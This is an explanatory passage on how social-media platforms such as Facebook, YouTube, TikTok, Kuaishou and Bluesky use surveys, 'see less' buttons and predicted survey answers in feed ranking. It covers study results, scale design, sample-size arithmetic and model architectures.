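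Politics may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Facebook research by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that research, ranking on engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking on stated preferences did. People may favour their own party on reflection, not just on impulse.

### Does the gap show that people act on impulse?

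Milli and colleagues argue that if the ranking gave people what they would deliberately choose, people would say they wanted the posts it showed them. The audit provides some evidence that engagement reflects impulses, but it didn't record what anyone clicked. It compared users' answers with the posts that Twitter chose, and those choices depended on Twitter's predictions and weights as well as on users' behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a report from the news site Platformer, published during the audit, that Twitter had built a special system to show people Elon Musk's posts first. If users didn't want those posts, that isn't evidence that they lacked self-control.

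The ranked feed also contained more posts from strangers, fewer posts from news outlets, and about half as many links. Users may have preferred the political posts in the chronological feed because they came from sources they knew. A chronological feed also doesn't perfectly record what people have deliberately chosen. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching the ranking off.

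People can also engage deliberately with things they don't want to see. Ines might reply to the sneering post about the referee because she thinks someone should defend him. She could stand by that reply and still want fewer such posts. The platform would then be wrong to treat her reply as a request for more.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some evidence of such a difference. They asked 715 American users of X in 2024 about their values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They compared the order of each user's values with the order in the posts, using a correlation that is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, and was −0.15 for the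 values that X's ranking promoted.

The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X then shows them more of those posts. X's ranking formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a like. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because replies were only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, and the actions the researchers could analyse came from 149 people. Also, someone who values caring doesn't necessarily want to read posts about it.

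People might tell a researcher that they want calm, fair-minded posts because that sounds better, which could create a gap between their answers and what they engage with. This probably happened to some extent. But if users in the Twitter audit had mainly been trying to look fair-minded, they would have rejected attacks on their opponents, and they largely didn't.

Both studies recruited people who do paid online tasks, and Kim and colleagues required more than six hours of such work a week. These people are practiced at answering questions and may answer more carefully than someone who sees a survey while scrolling. The Twitter participants were also younger (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The exact averages are therefore unreliable for Twitter as a whole, but the ranked feed was more partisan and hostile for both left-leaning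 and right-leaning users.

### Rating a post and living with a feed

The Twitter audit counted every post equally, including posts that people would normally have scrolled past in half a second. A user could dislike six posts out of ten and still enjoy the feed because the other four were excellent. A user could also like each post on its own but get tired of seeing forty of the same kind.

In two experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose values that mattered to them, and researchers reordered their X feeds to match. Users could tell the reordered feed from the usual one when neither was labeled, though they found it harder when they had combined more values. Being able to recognize their values in a feed doesn't mean users would be happier using it.

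Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial on the social network Bluesky, in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third gave more prominence to constructive conversation and less to toxic posts and people who post very often.

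The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This suggests that the pattern in the Twitter audit isn't limited to one company or to a few posts at the top of a feed. After the election, people on the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did.

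The choice of feed changed what people saw and how much they enjoyed the platform, but people on the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than the others. A platform that tracked only those actions could have missed the difference in enjoyment. The trial doesn't show what would happen if people used a feed based on their own answers, because the researchers designed the third feed themselves.

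## Survey questions about single posts, and requests to see less

The Twitter audit asked people whether they wanted to see posts like the one they were shown. Platforms have asked many other questions, such as whether a post was worth someone's time, matched their interests or inspired them. Ines might say yes to one of these questions and no to another about the same post, so the choice of question partly decides what reaches the top of her feed.

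### Facebook's questions from 2015 to 2021

An early Facebook survey, described by Tas and Chiraphadhanakul in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), showed people two posts that could appear in their feed and asked which they would rather see. If people picked the one that Facebook had ranked lower, the company took that as a sign that its ranking needed work. It surveyed tens of thousands of people a day and began using their choices to rank viral posts. Hoaxes, for example, attracted plenty of comments and shares, but people said they would rather see something else. If enough people preferred other posts to a particular viral one, Facebook could now show it lower down. If they preferred the viral post, its ranking stayed the same.

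In 2019 Facebook started asking users about single posts: "Is this post worth your time?" According to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), the company first used the answers to rank links, then photos and videos as well from that August. It also asked people to list their closest friends, and later how interested they were in a particular Page and how important a particular group was to them. Those questions are about sources, so one answer affects many posts. Facebook looked for what people had in common with the friends they listed, such as appearing in the same photos or checking in at the same places, and used these patterns to guess which other people's posts they most wanted to see.

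These surveys were mainly a way to find posts to move up. In July 2020 Facebook said it was also using surveys, along with hides and reports, to predict what people would not want to see. The following spring it announced tests of several more questions in Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. One asked whether a post was inspirational, because people had said that uplifting posts motivated them. Another asked whether people wanted more or fewer posts about a topic such as cooking, sports or politics. Facebook also planned to look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of.

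### What platforms ask now

The "worth your time" question has outlasted most of these experiments. Meta lists it among the surveys it uses for Facebook's predictions, and Meta researchers compared it with two other questions between December 2024 and January 2025 (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*). They collected 76,263 answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and 58,872 to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" from users in 18 countries. The third question asked how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen.

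Facebook now uses the question about interests to rank Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in randomly chosen viewing sessions and asks for an answer from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no before training a model on them.

Different videos can score well on the two questions. Ines judges whether a video was "worth your time" by looking back and comparing it with whatever else she might have done, while for the question about interests she judges whether it suits her. If she is repairing her roof, a slow and badly explained video about slates could match her interests well and still waste ten minutes. Meta argues that a good match also depends on things like mood, sound and production style, but Ines may think only of the topic when she answers.

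The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Li and colleagues chose this question to learn how people experience a video at the time. They cite Kahneman's idea of experienced utility, and argue that a question about interests captures something longer-lasting. The war footage that Ines thinks she ought to see would probably do badly on Kuaishou's question, though it might do better on either of Meta's.

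A survey question can also be about a topic that a model has inferred from someone's viewing. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of thousands of Americans in which a language model labeled a group of videos each person had watched. People then rated how well the label summarized the videos and how interested they were in seeing more on that topic. Over 80% said the label fitted very or extremely closely, but 71% were strongly interested in more. At least 9% therefore thought the label fitted closely but were not strongly interested in seeing more.

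Other questions are about a single quality of a post. Ines may find a photograph of a kitchen visually appealing but have no use for pictures of kitchens, and she may find a video about a rescue worker inspiring but want only one such video a week. Answers to narrow questions are easier to interpret, but the platform still has to decide how much beauty or inspiration should count. Pinterest, where people collect images, has also used surveys to find out what its users value. In late 2025, Kapil, Giemza and colleagues described some of what it had learned.

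Bakhshi and colleagues found signs that people treat the questions differently. For videos about learning, motivation or DIY, answers to the question about returning correlated more closely with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology or fashion, they correlated more closely with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). Before running the surveys, the researchers interviewed eight Americans for about half an hour each, and seven could reliably tell the question about returning from the other two. The interviews were a useful check on the English wording, but they can't show that translated versions mean the same thing in the other 17 countries.

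Platforms also differ in which videos they ask about. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so that people have something to judge. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people about randomly chosen videos, including ones they had skipped. Kuaishou's method probably produces better-informed answers, but it leaves out many of the videos people like least. If Ines swipes away every sneering video about a referee within two seconds, Kuaishou's survey will never record her dislike.

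Li and colleagues checked their question by comparing the answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than usual, and dissatisfied people engaged less. This suggests that people weren't tapping at random. It doesn't show that the answers are a better guide than behaviour to what people want, because that depends mostly on cases where the two disagree.

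### How wording changes the answers

Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had found that people often answered differently when asked whether a post would anger other people rather than whether it made them angry themselves. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions about other people because respondents may be reluctant to admit things about themselves.

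However, the indirect question is about other people's reactions, not the user's own. Ines might find the post about the referee silly but know that it will infuriate half the town. Her answer about other people would then mislead a platform that wants to spare her from getting angry, though it may be more useful than a direct answer if the platform is looking for posts that start fights.

Platforms have sometimes chosen a survey question for the answers it produces. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. A platform can also use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision to push certain posts down. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other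 measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may be good at finding bad posts, but the company can't cite the answers as independent proof that users share its idea of quality, because it would have dropped the question if the answers hadn't matched its own measures.

### Why "worth your time" is a low bar

Workshop participants also said that it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The "worth your time" question has this problem because a post may take only a few seconds to read, and most posts in a feed already ranked for the user are probably worth that much time. In practice, the question did little to separate posts that people found somewhat worthwhile from those they found very worthwhile.

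YouTube dealt with this in 2018 by making four of its five options favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". By 2021 it was using its star ratings to measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. It asked anyone who gave one or two stars to explain the rating.

An invented example shows what the superlatives can add. Suppose 1,000 people rate the post about mending a roof and another 1,000 rate the post about the referee. The table shows their answers on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5 and on YouTube's 2018 scale.

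| Ordinary scale | YouTube's 2018 scale | Roof post | Referee post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Not good | 80 | 120 |
| 4 | Good | 420 | 430 |
| 5 | Very good | 200 | 350 |
| 5 | Extremely good | 180 | 80 |
| 5 | Absolutely outstanding | 120 | 20 |

On the ordinary scale, the posts look almost equally good. If the platform counts 4s and 5s as "yes", the roof post gets 92% and the referee post 88%. A model that predicted "yes" every time would be right for 90% of the answers without learning anything about either post. On YouTube's scale, 30% of people rate the roof post extremely good or better, compared with 10% for the referee post.

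The difference also affects how many answers the platform needs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who say "yes" to each post. As a rough standard, the platform can distinguish the posts when the gap between these shares is twice its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The number of answers it needs about each post is then:

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

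With shares of 92% and 88%, n is about 450. With 30% and 10%, it is 30.

This matters because answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. At that rate, 450 answers would take at least 4.5 million views, and 30 would take at least 300,000. A survey-prediction model can combine answers about many posts, so it doesn't need this many answers for each post, but it still learns less from each answer when nearly all are the same.

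The superlatives help only if people use them to distinguish between posts. Some people might call almost everything outstanding and others almost nothing, and then the extra options would mostly measure temperament. YouTube's scale also doesn't separate slightly dull videos from revolting ones, since "not good" covers both. A platform that mainly wants to find excellent posts may accept that, but one that wants to remove bad posts needs more unfavourable options.

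Asking people to choose between two posts, as Facebook did in 2015, keeps ratings from piling up at the top mark because people can't give it to both. But it doesn't show whether they wanted either post. The platform would also have to pick the pairs with some care, since it learns very little from a choice between a superb post and a terrible one.

### Pressing a button to see less

A survey and a button may both offer people the chance to see less of something, but the results mean different things.

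Suppose 10,000 people see the post about the referee and 20 press "not interested". The platform can't tell how many of the other 9,980 also disliked the post but scrolled on. If it instead asks 200 randomly chosen viewers whether they want fewer posts like it, and 15 of the 50 who answer say yes, it can estimate that 30% of viewers do. The platform knows how many people it asked, but the estimate could still be wrong by chance or because of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

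Meta introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook in 2022. Its engineers normally train a model by treating an action as a "yes" and the absence of that action as a "no". According to Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), a model trained this way would have predicted that most people would almost never press either button, and its predictions would hardly have affected anyone's feed. The company therefore trained the model only to predict which button a user would be more likely to press if they pressed one. The model could estimate this for any post, even for users who had never pressed either button.

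Meta had a few orders of magnitude less data on these buttons than on likes. Someone who likes posts every day might press "Show Less" once a month. So the company first trained the model to predict actions such as likes and shares, then adjusted it using data from the two buttons. As a result, the model's estimates for people who never press the buttons depend heavily on their engagement, the signal the buttons were partly meant to correct.

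Pressing "Show Less" can also be ambiguous. Someone who presses it on a cousin's post about a new convertible might want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. People sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have had enough. A survey could ask what they meant, though each extra question makes them more likely to ignore it.

Meta later combined a user control with something closer to a survey on Reels. Social Media Today reported that Meta would put the buttons in a menu on every video and would also prompt people for feedback at the bottom of the screen.

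### How few people use the controls

Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used any controls other than following accounts. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, put the figure at 1% or 2% in an interview in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Twitter estimated in a 2022 study that between 1% and 10% of users had switched off its ranked feed. Facebook found in the same year that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

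Low use of a setting doesn't always mean people are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two versions of a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn it on themselves, 0.72% did, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. Many of that 35% probably had no strong view, but the comparison shows how little a platform can infer when someone doesn't change a setting.

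Convenience also affects how much people use controls. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through methods such as prompting people or putting the control on every post. Stray thinks people use the X in the corner of Facebook and Instagram posts more than other controls because it is always visible.

People who do press the button may have ulterior motives. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported posts and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms now limit how much these reports can affect what other people see, or give each user a trust score. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because campaigners can't arrange to receive one, though anyone who does receive one can still answer strategically.

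Content controls can be informative even when people rarely use them. *CLEAR* (2026) studies Instagram Reels viewers who had declared at least one interest, and compares recommended videos that the system linked to a declared interest with other recommendations. The linked videos received 6.44 positive taps on content controls for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for the others. Viewers also liked the linked videos slightly more often, but spent 10% less time on them and were more likely to skip them within three seconds. A ranking based mainly on viewing time could therefore have placed these videos lower. The comparison is only descriptive, and the two groups of videos may have differed in length or in other ways that affect viewing time.

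### Facebook's prediction of dislikes

Facebook finished introducing the X button in September 2021. Pressing it hides a post and reduces the number of similar posts the user sees. In 2022 the company used this kind of feedback to train a model that predicts whether someone will dislike a post, and tested adding its predictions to the ranking. Users' ratings rose relative to a control group's, by 3.3% on "worth your time", 3.9% on whether a post helped them understand political issues, and 4.3% on whether it led to useful political discussions. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

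The survey results are more persuasive because Facebook trained the model on people hiding posts rather than on survey answers. A model trained to predict "worth your time" answers could raise the score partly by exploiting quirks in how people answer that question. Only a few people press the X, but the survey answers still improved, so their presses contain information about what a wider group would say if asked.

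The size of the improvement is harder to judge because it depends on where the ratings started. If 90% of answers were already favourable, a relative rise of 3.3% would bring the share to 93% and eliminate about 30% of the unfavourable answers. If only half were favourable, the same rise would eliminate about 3% of the unfavourable answers. Cunningham and colleagues, who take their figures from leaked documents, don't report the starting level or any effect on retention.

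### Whether the buttons work

In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether pressing a button changes a user's YouTube feed. They analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos.

The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what the button did. Pressing it sent YouTube a "dislike" in one group, "not interested" in another and "don't recommend channel" in a third. In a fourth, it removed the video from the person's watch history. The button did nothing in the placebo group, and another group had no extra button. Because people in the placebo group also pressed the button, Mozilla could separate the effect of the message from any differences between people who press such buttons and people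 who don't.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains how the researchers judged the results. They treated any later recommendation that resembled a rejected video as unwanted. Research assistants classified about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model classified the rest of the 163 million pairs. Gizmodo reported how many unwanted recommendations each message prevented compared with the placebo:

| Message to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
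|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

According to 9to5Google, YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. If Ines rejects one video about a referee, Mozilla counts similar videos as failures, while YouTube could say that she rejected only that video. Mozilla accepts that a single press may not justify permanently suppressing a topic. YouTube's objection is fair for "dislike", which may be a comment on one bad video. It is weaker for "not interested", since people who press that button are presumably trying to change what they see next, and almost nine-tenths of the similar videos still appeared.

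Mozilla collected these data between December 2021 and June 2022, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Other platforms have added or strengthened such buttons. X gives a large negative weight to the predicted chance that a user will press "not interested". Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

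The best recent evidence comes from *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of TikTok that used automated accounts. One account signaled an interest in cooking by searching for the topic, watching 25 of the results and then watching every cooking video among the next 200 in its feed. Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the cooking account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that they could treat each one differently from the same starting point.

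Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested" had watched each one before pressing the button, so TikTok gave the button press more weight than the viewing.

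Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, with no clear difference in the other five. But people may not find the button, because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

The TikTok and YouTube audits tested different behaviour, which may be why TikTok's button looks much more effective than YouTube's did. The automated accounts on TikTok rejected every video they saw on a topic. The Mozilla volunteers on YouTube who rejected any videos rejected about five each, over as much as seven months. A system may respond well to persistent objections to one topic but barely at all to occasional ones. Most real users are probably closer to Mozilla's volunteers, and may object even less often, since the volunteers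 were motivated enough to install an extension.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasted by having some accounts stop objecting after 200 videos and start watching the topic again. In five of the fifteen runs, an account that had used the button then saw significantly more of the topic than one that kept pressing it. The same happened in eleven runs for accounts that had only skipped videos.

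Whether that is a fault depends on why someone starts watching again. If Ines got bored with cooking videos and later wanted to watch them again, showing her more was right. If she is trying to give up betting and watches a tipster's video in a weak moment, she may want her earlier request to count for more than her latest behaviour. A "Not Interested" button can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't let her say how long the request should last.

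### The European Commission's guidelines on minors

The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on protecting minors online that minors' feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. It says platforms should permanently remove content that a minor reports or hides, and show less of anything similar. The guidelines aren't binding, but Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface* reports that they will serve as a reference for judging whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

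The Commission also wants platforms to rely less on engagement when they choose what to show minors. It defines "implicit engagement-based signals" as data from which a platform infers preferences, such as viewing time and click rates. Platforms should use these only after assessing whether doing so is in the minor's best interests. They should prioritize "explicit user-provided signals", which include surveys, reports and topics that the minor has deliberately selected. The Commission also expects platforms to take account of feedback such as "Show me less/more", "This makes me feel uncomfortable" and "This is not for me" when they rank content.

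A platform could follow this advice without changing much. The Commission doesn't say how much weight counts as priority, and a survey term with a small weight would rarely change the order of Ines's feed. Its definition also covers "interactions that indicate users' explicit preferences", which might include likes. Kaplan and colleagues call a like an explicit signal, while Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement. A platform that treated likes as explicit signals could say that it already gave priority to what minors had told it.

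The Commission puts surveys and buttons in the same category, although they reach different people. It notes elsewhere in the guidelines that users tend not to change their default settings. If minors are like other users, most will rarely press a button to see less, and a platform that relied only on button presses would learn almost nothing about most of them. The guidelines recommend asking minors which topics interest them when they create an account and regularly afterwards, which would give the platform some explicit information about nearly all of them. A random survey could do the same for individual posts, but each minor would answer only a handful of questions, and the platform would have to predict their other answers.

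## Predicting survey answers for posts nobody was asked about

Kuaishou gets fewer than one questionnaire answer per 10,000 video views. If Ines watched 200 videos a day, then at Kuaishou's rates of asking and answering she would see about one questionnaire a day and answer at most one every 50 days.

A video with 10,000 views would get at most one answer on average, and would have at least a 37% chance of getting none. A platform with a billion views a day could still collect up to 100,000 answers daily, but it would almost never have one from Ines about the post it might show her next. Even if she answered every question, the platform would still need a prediction, because it has to rank each post before she sees it.

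### From a few answers to every post

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, predicting a survey answer is no different in principle from predicting a like. The platform looks for patterns in the cases where it knows the answer and applies them to the cases where it doesn't. Bakhshi and colleagues describe how Meta did this for the question about returning for similar posts:

1. Meta gathers information about the user and the video, such as its existing engagement predictions, recent rates of engagement, details of the content and signs of negative feedback. Each of these inputs is a feature.
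2. It turns each answer into a yes or a no. "Likely" and "Very likely" count as yes, while "Unlikely" and "Very unlikely" count as no. It leaves out neutral answers, because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart.
3. Training software finds the weights on the features that make the model's probabilities fit these answers best. A penalty on large weights makes it less likely to fit coincidences.
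4. The trained model calculates a probability for any user and any video.
5. Meta uses this probability to raise or lower the video's score.

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = b + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the features, the v's are their weights, and b is a starting value. These weights come from the survey answers, unlike the weights in the ranking formula, which the company chooses.

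Suppose a platform has trained such a model on "worth your time" answers and applies it to the sneering post about the referee (A) and the post about mending a roof (B). The model's first three features are the engagement predictions used earlier for these posts. The fourth is 1 if a post gives practical instructions and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Post A: value | Post A: adds | Post B: value | Post B: adds |
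|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 0.05 | | 0.05 |
| Like | 5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reply | −20 | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| "Not interested" | −100 | 0.002 | −0.20 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
| Practical instructions | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| **Total (z)** | | | **−0.85** | | **0.40** |
| **Probability of "yes"** | | | **0.30** | | **0.60** |

The ranking formula gives a predicted reply a large positive weight, but here the weight is negative. In this example, people were less likely to call a post worth their time if they were likely to reply to it. The earlier ranking example used these same survey predictions. There, a weight of 0.5 moved the roof post to the top, with 0.407 points compared with 0.344 for the referee post.

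Bakhshi and colleagues instead add a fixed boost to a video's score if its predicted probability is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, they lower the score by an amount that grows as the probability falls. They don't change scores for probabilities in between. If a platform applied this rule to Ines's two posts, the roof post would get no boost. The referee post would lose at most 0.08 points, and even then its score of 0.114 would be just above the roof post's 0.107.

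Thresholds limit the damage from uncertain predictions but don't remove it. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a yes. They accepted more mistakes at the lower threshold, below which only 60% would get a no. People would therefore have said they were likely to come back for about two in five of the videos that the rule marks down.

### What counts as a yes

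How a platform turns answers into yes or no also affects which posts do well. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok survey with three answers: "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The paper's model predicts whether someone would choose "I don't like it", and treats the other two answers the same.

Suppose 100 people rate a rude prank video and another 100 rate a quiet clip of a harbour. The prank gets 60 likes, 10 neutral answers and 30 dislikes. The harbour clip gets 30 likes, 60 neutral answers and 10 dislikes. The harbour clip scores higher under TikTok's coding, because only 10% of people dislike it, compared with 30% for the prank. It also scores higher if the platform drops the neutral answers, since 75% of the remaining answers are favourable, compared with 67% for the prank. But if the platform counts likes as a share of all answers,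 the prank scores higher, by 60% to 30%.

These choices also depend on what the platform wants to achieve. A platform that wants to spare people unpleasant videos might prefer TikTok's coding, though it could then promote inoffensive videos that nobody much wants. YouTube said in 2021 that it counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars, which excluded three-star videos.

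YouTube also kept some answers out of the training data to test the model's predictions against them. Yu and colleagues also check whether the predictions are too high or too low on average. For TikTok's survey about sexual content, the first version of the model predicted about 15% too many complaints. Weighting the answers to correct for nonresponse reduced the error to about 2%. Such an error matters in a weighted sum because predictions that are uniformly too high have the same effect as a larger weight.

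### Sharing a network or adding a layer

The platform also has to decide how to combine a small number of survey answers with a huge amount of behavioural data. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a single neural network at YouTube that predicted both engagement, such as clicks, and responses meant to capture satisfaction, such as whether someone would like a video or how they would rate it.

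The network contained several smaller networks, called experts, which all the predictions could use. Each prediction had its own gate, a component that determined how much to draw on each expert. An expert can learn from clicks that two videos appeal to similar people, for instance, and the rating prediction can then use that pattern without needing thousands of ratings of both videos. The gates let the rating prediction rely less on experts that are useful only for predicting clicks.

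People may also click a YouTube video just because it is at the top of the list. Kumthekar and colleagues added a small side network to estimate this effect, so that the main network's estimates of preference wouldn't include it.

YouTube has continued to use surveys. According to Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube said that it uses survey responses, along with likes and dislikes, to find out how viewers feel about the time they spend. Google researchers have also kept working on the shortage of survey answers. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021) and a later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), they train a recommender by rewarding it for predicted satisfaction as well as engagement.

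To predict answers to its interest survey on Facebook Reels, Meta leaves its large ranking model unchanged and trains a lightweight layer on top. The layer's inputs are the large model's predictions and new features about the user's behaviour, the user's interests and the video. It outputs the probability that the user would say the video matched their interests.

A small layer has few weights to learn, so the thousands of answers that Meta collects each day are enough to train it. It is also easier to interpret than a large network, and Meta can retrain it without changing the predictions that everything else depends on. The disadvantage is that it relies on the large model's predictions. If those don't distinguish a clear video about roof repairs from a muddled one, the layer will have difficulty distinguishing them too.

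Meta compared the layer with the rule it had used before to guess people's interests. Accuracy, the share of all guesses that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that really were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the comparison were matches, which makes it possible to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 videos:

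| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Non-matches wrongly called matches | 191 | 151 |
| Non-matches correctly left out | 416 | 456 |

The old rule is a weak baseline. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 607 times in 1,000, slightly more often than the rule, though it would have found no matches. The survey model clearly does better than both, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

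Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The formula for a video's final score now includes the model's prediction, which modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one.

Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when it picks the candidates for ranking. It combines the predictions into a profile of each user's interests, and it trains its candidate-search models to imitate the survey model. This could matter more than the boost at the end, because the final formula can't raise a video that was never a candidate. But the search models then learn from predicted answers rather than real ones, so they may copy the survey model's mistakes.

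### Keeping the answers separate from behaviour

Engineers at Kuaishou worried that behavioural data would outweigh survey answers in a network trained on both, since there are at least 10,000 views for every answer. They could give each answer more weight, but Li and colleagues warn that training the main model directly on so few answers could make it unstable. Their system, EASQ, therefore uses a separate set of parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training, to learn from the answers.

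Part of this separate set is a low-rank module. One layer of a neural network is essentially a large grid of numbers. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million numbers, far too many to adjust reliably with a few answers. A low-rank module leaves the grid unchanged and adds a correction, made by multiplying a 1,000 by 8 grid by an 8 by 1,000 grid, so only 16,000 numbers have to be learned. The correction can still affect every part of the large grid's output, but only in a limited number of patterns.

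The main ranking network and a second network that predicts questionnaire answers both use the sum of the large grid's output and the correction's output. Training the main network on clicks and watch time changes the large grid but not the correction, while training the second network on questionnaire answers changes the correction but not the large grid.

So far, the answers influence the ranking only through the correction. To give them more influence, Li and colleagues add a preference loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. They adapted it from a method for teaching language models which of two responses people prefer. For two videos, one with a better questionnaire answer than the other, the penalty is:

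loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(m₁/m₂) − log(q₁/q₂)])

Here m₁ and m₂ are the main network's outputs for the better and worse video, q₁ and q₂ are the questionnaire network's, and σ is the function that turned z into a probability above. Suppose the main network gives both videos 0.5, while the questionnaire network gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The penalty is then about 0.73. If the main network also gives 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.69, and it keeps falling as the gap between the main network's two outputs widens. Training therefore pushes the main network to score the video that people said satisfied them above the other one, and pushes a little harder when the main network's gap is smaller than the questionnaire network's.

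When someone opens the app, Kuaishou ranks videos using only the main network's output. EASQ changes a score already in the ranking formula, whereas TikTok and Meta add a separate survey term. This makes the influence of the answers harder to see from outside. If X trained its models this way and published its weights, a reader would find no weight for surveys, even if the answers had a large effect.

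EASQ did slightly better in offline tests than other ways of using the same answers. One of these was *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the missing answers and uses them to train the recommender. EASQ's top-ranked video had a favourable answer 47.7% of the time in one part of the platform and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for SAQRec. These differences may not be reliable. In the first part, all three of SAQRec's published hit rates are exact multiples of 1/32, as expected if there were only 32 test lists.

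The live test is more informative. It ran for seven days in both parts of the platform and compared EASQ with Kuaishou's existing system on 5.1% of its main traffic.

| Change with EASQ | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Comments | +0.179% | +0.978% |
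| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

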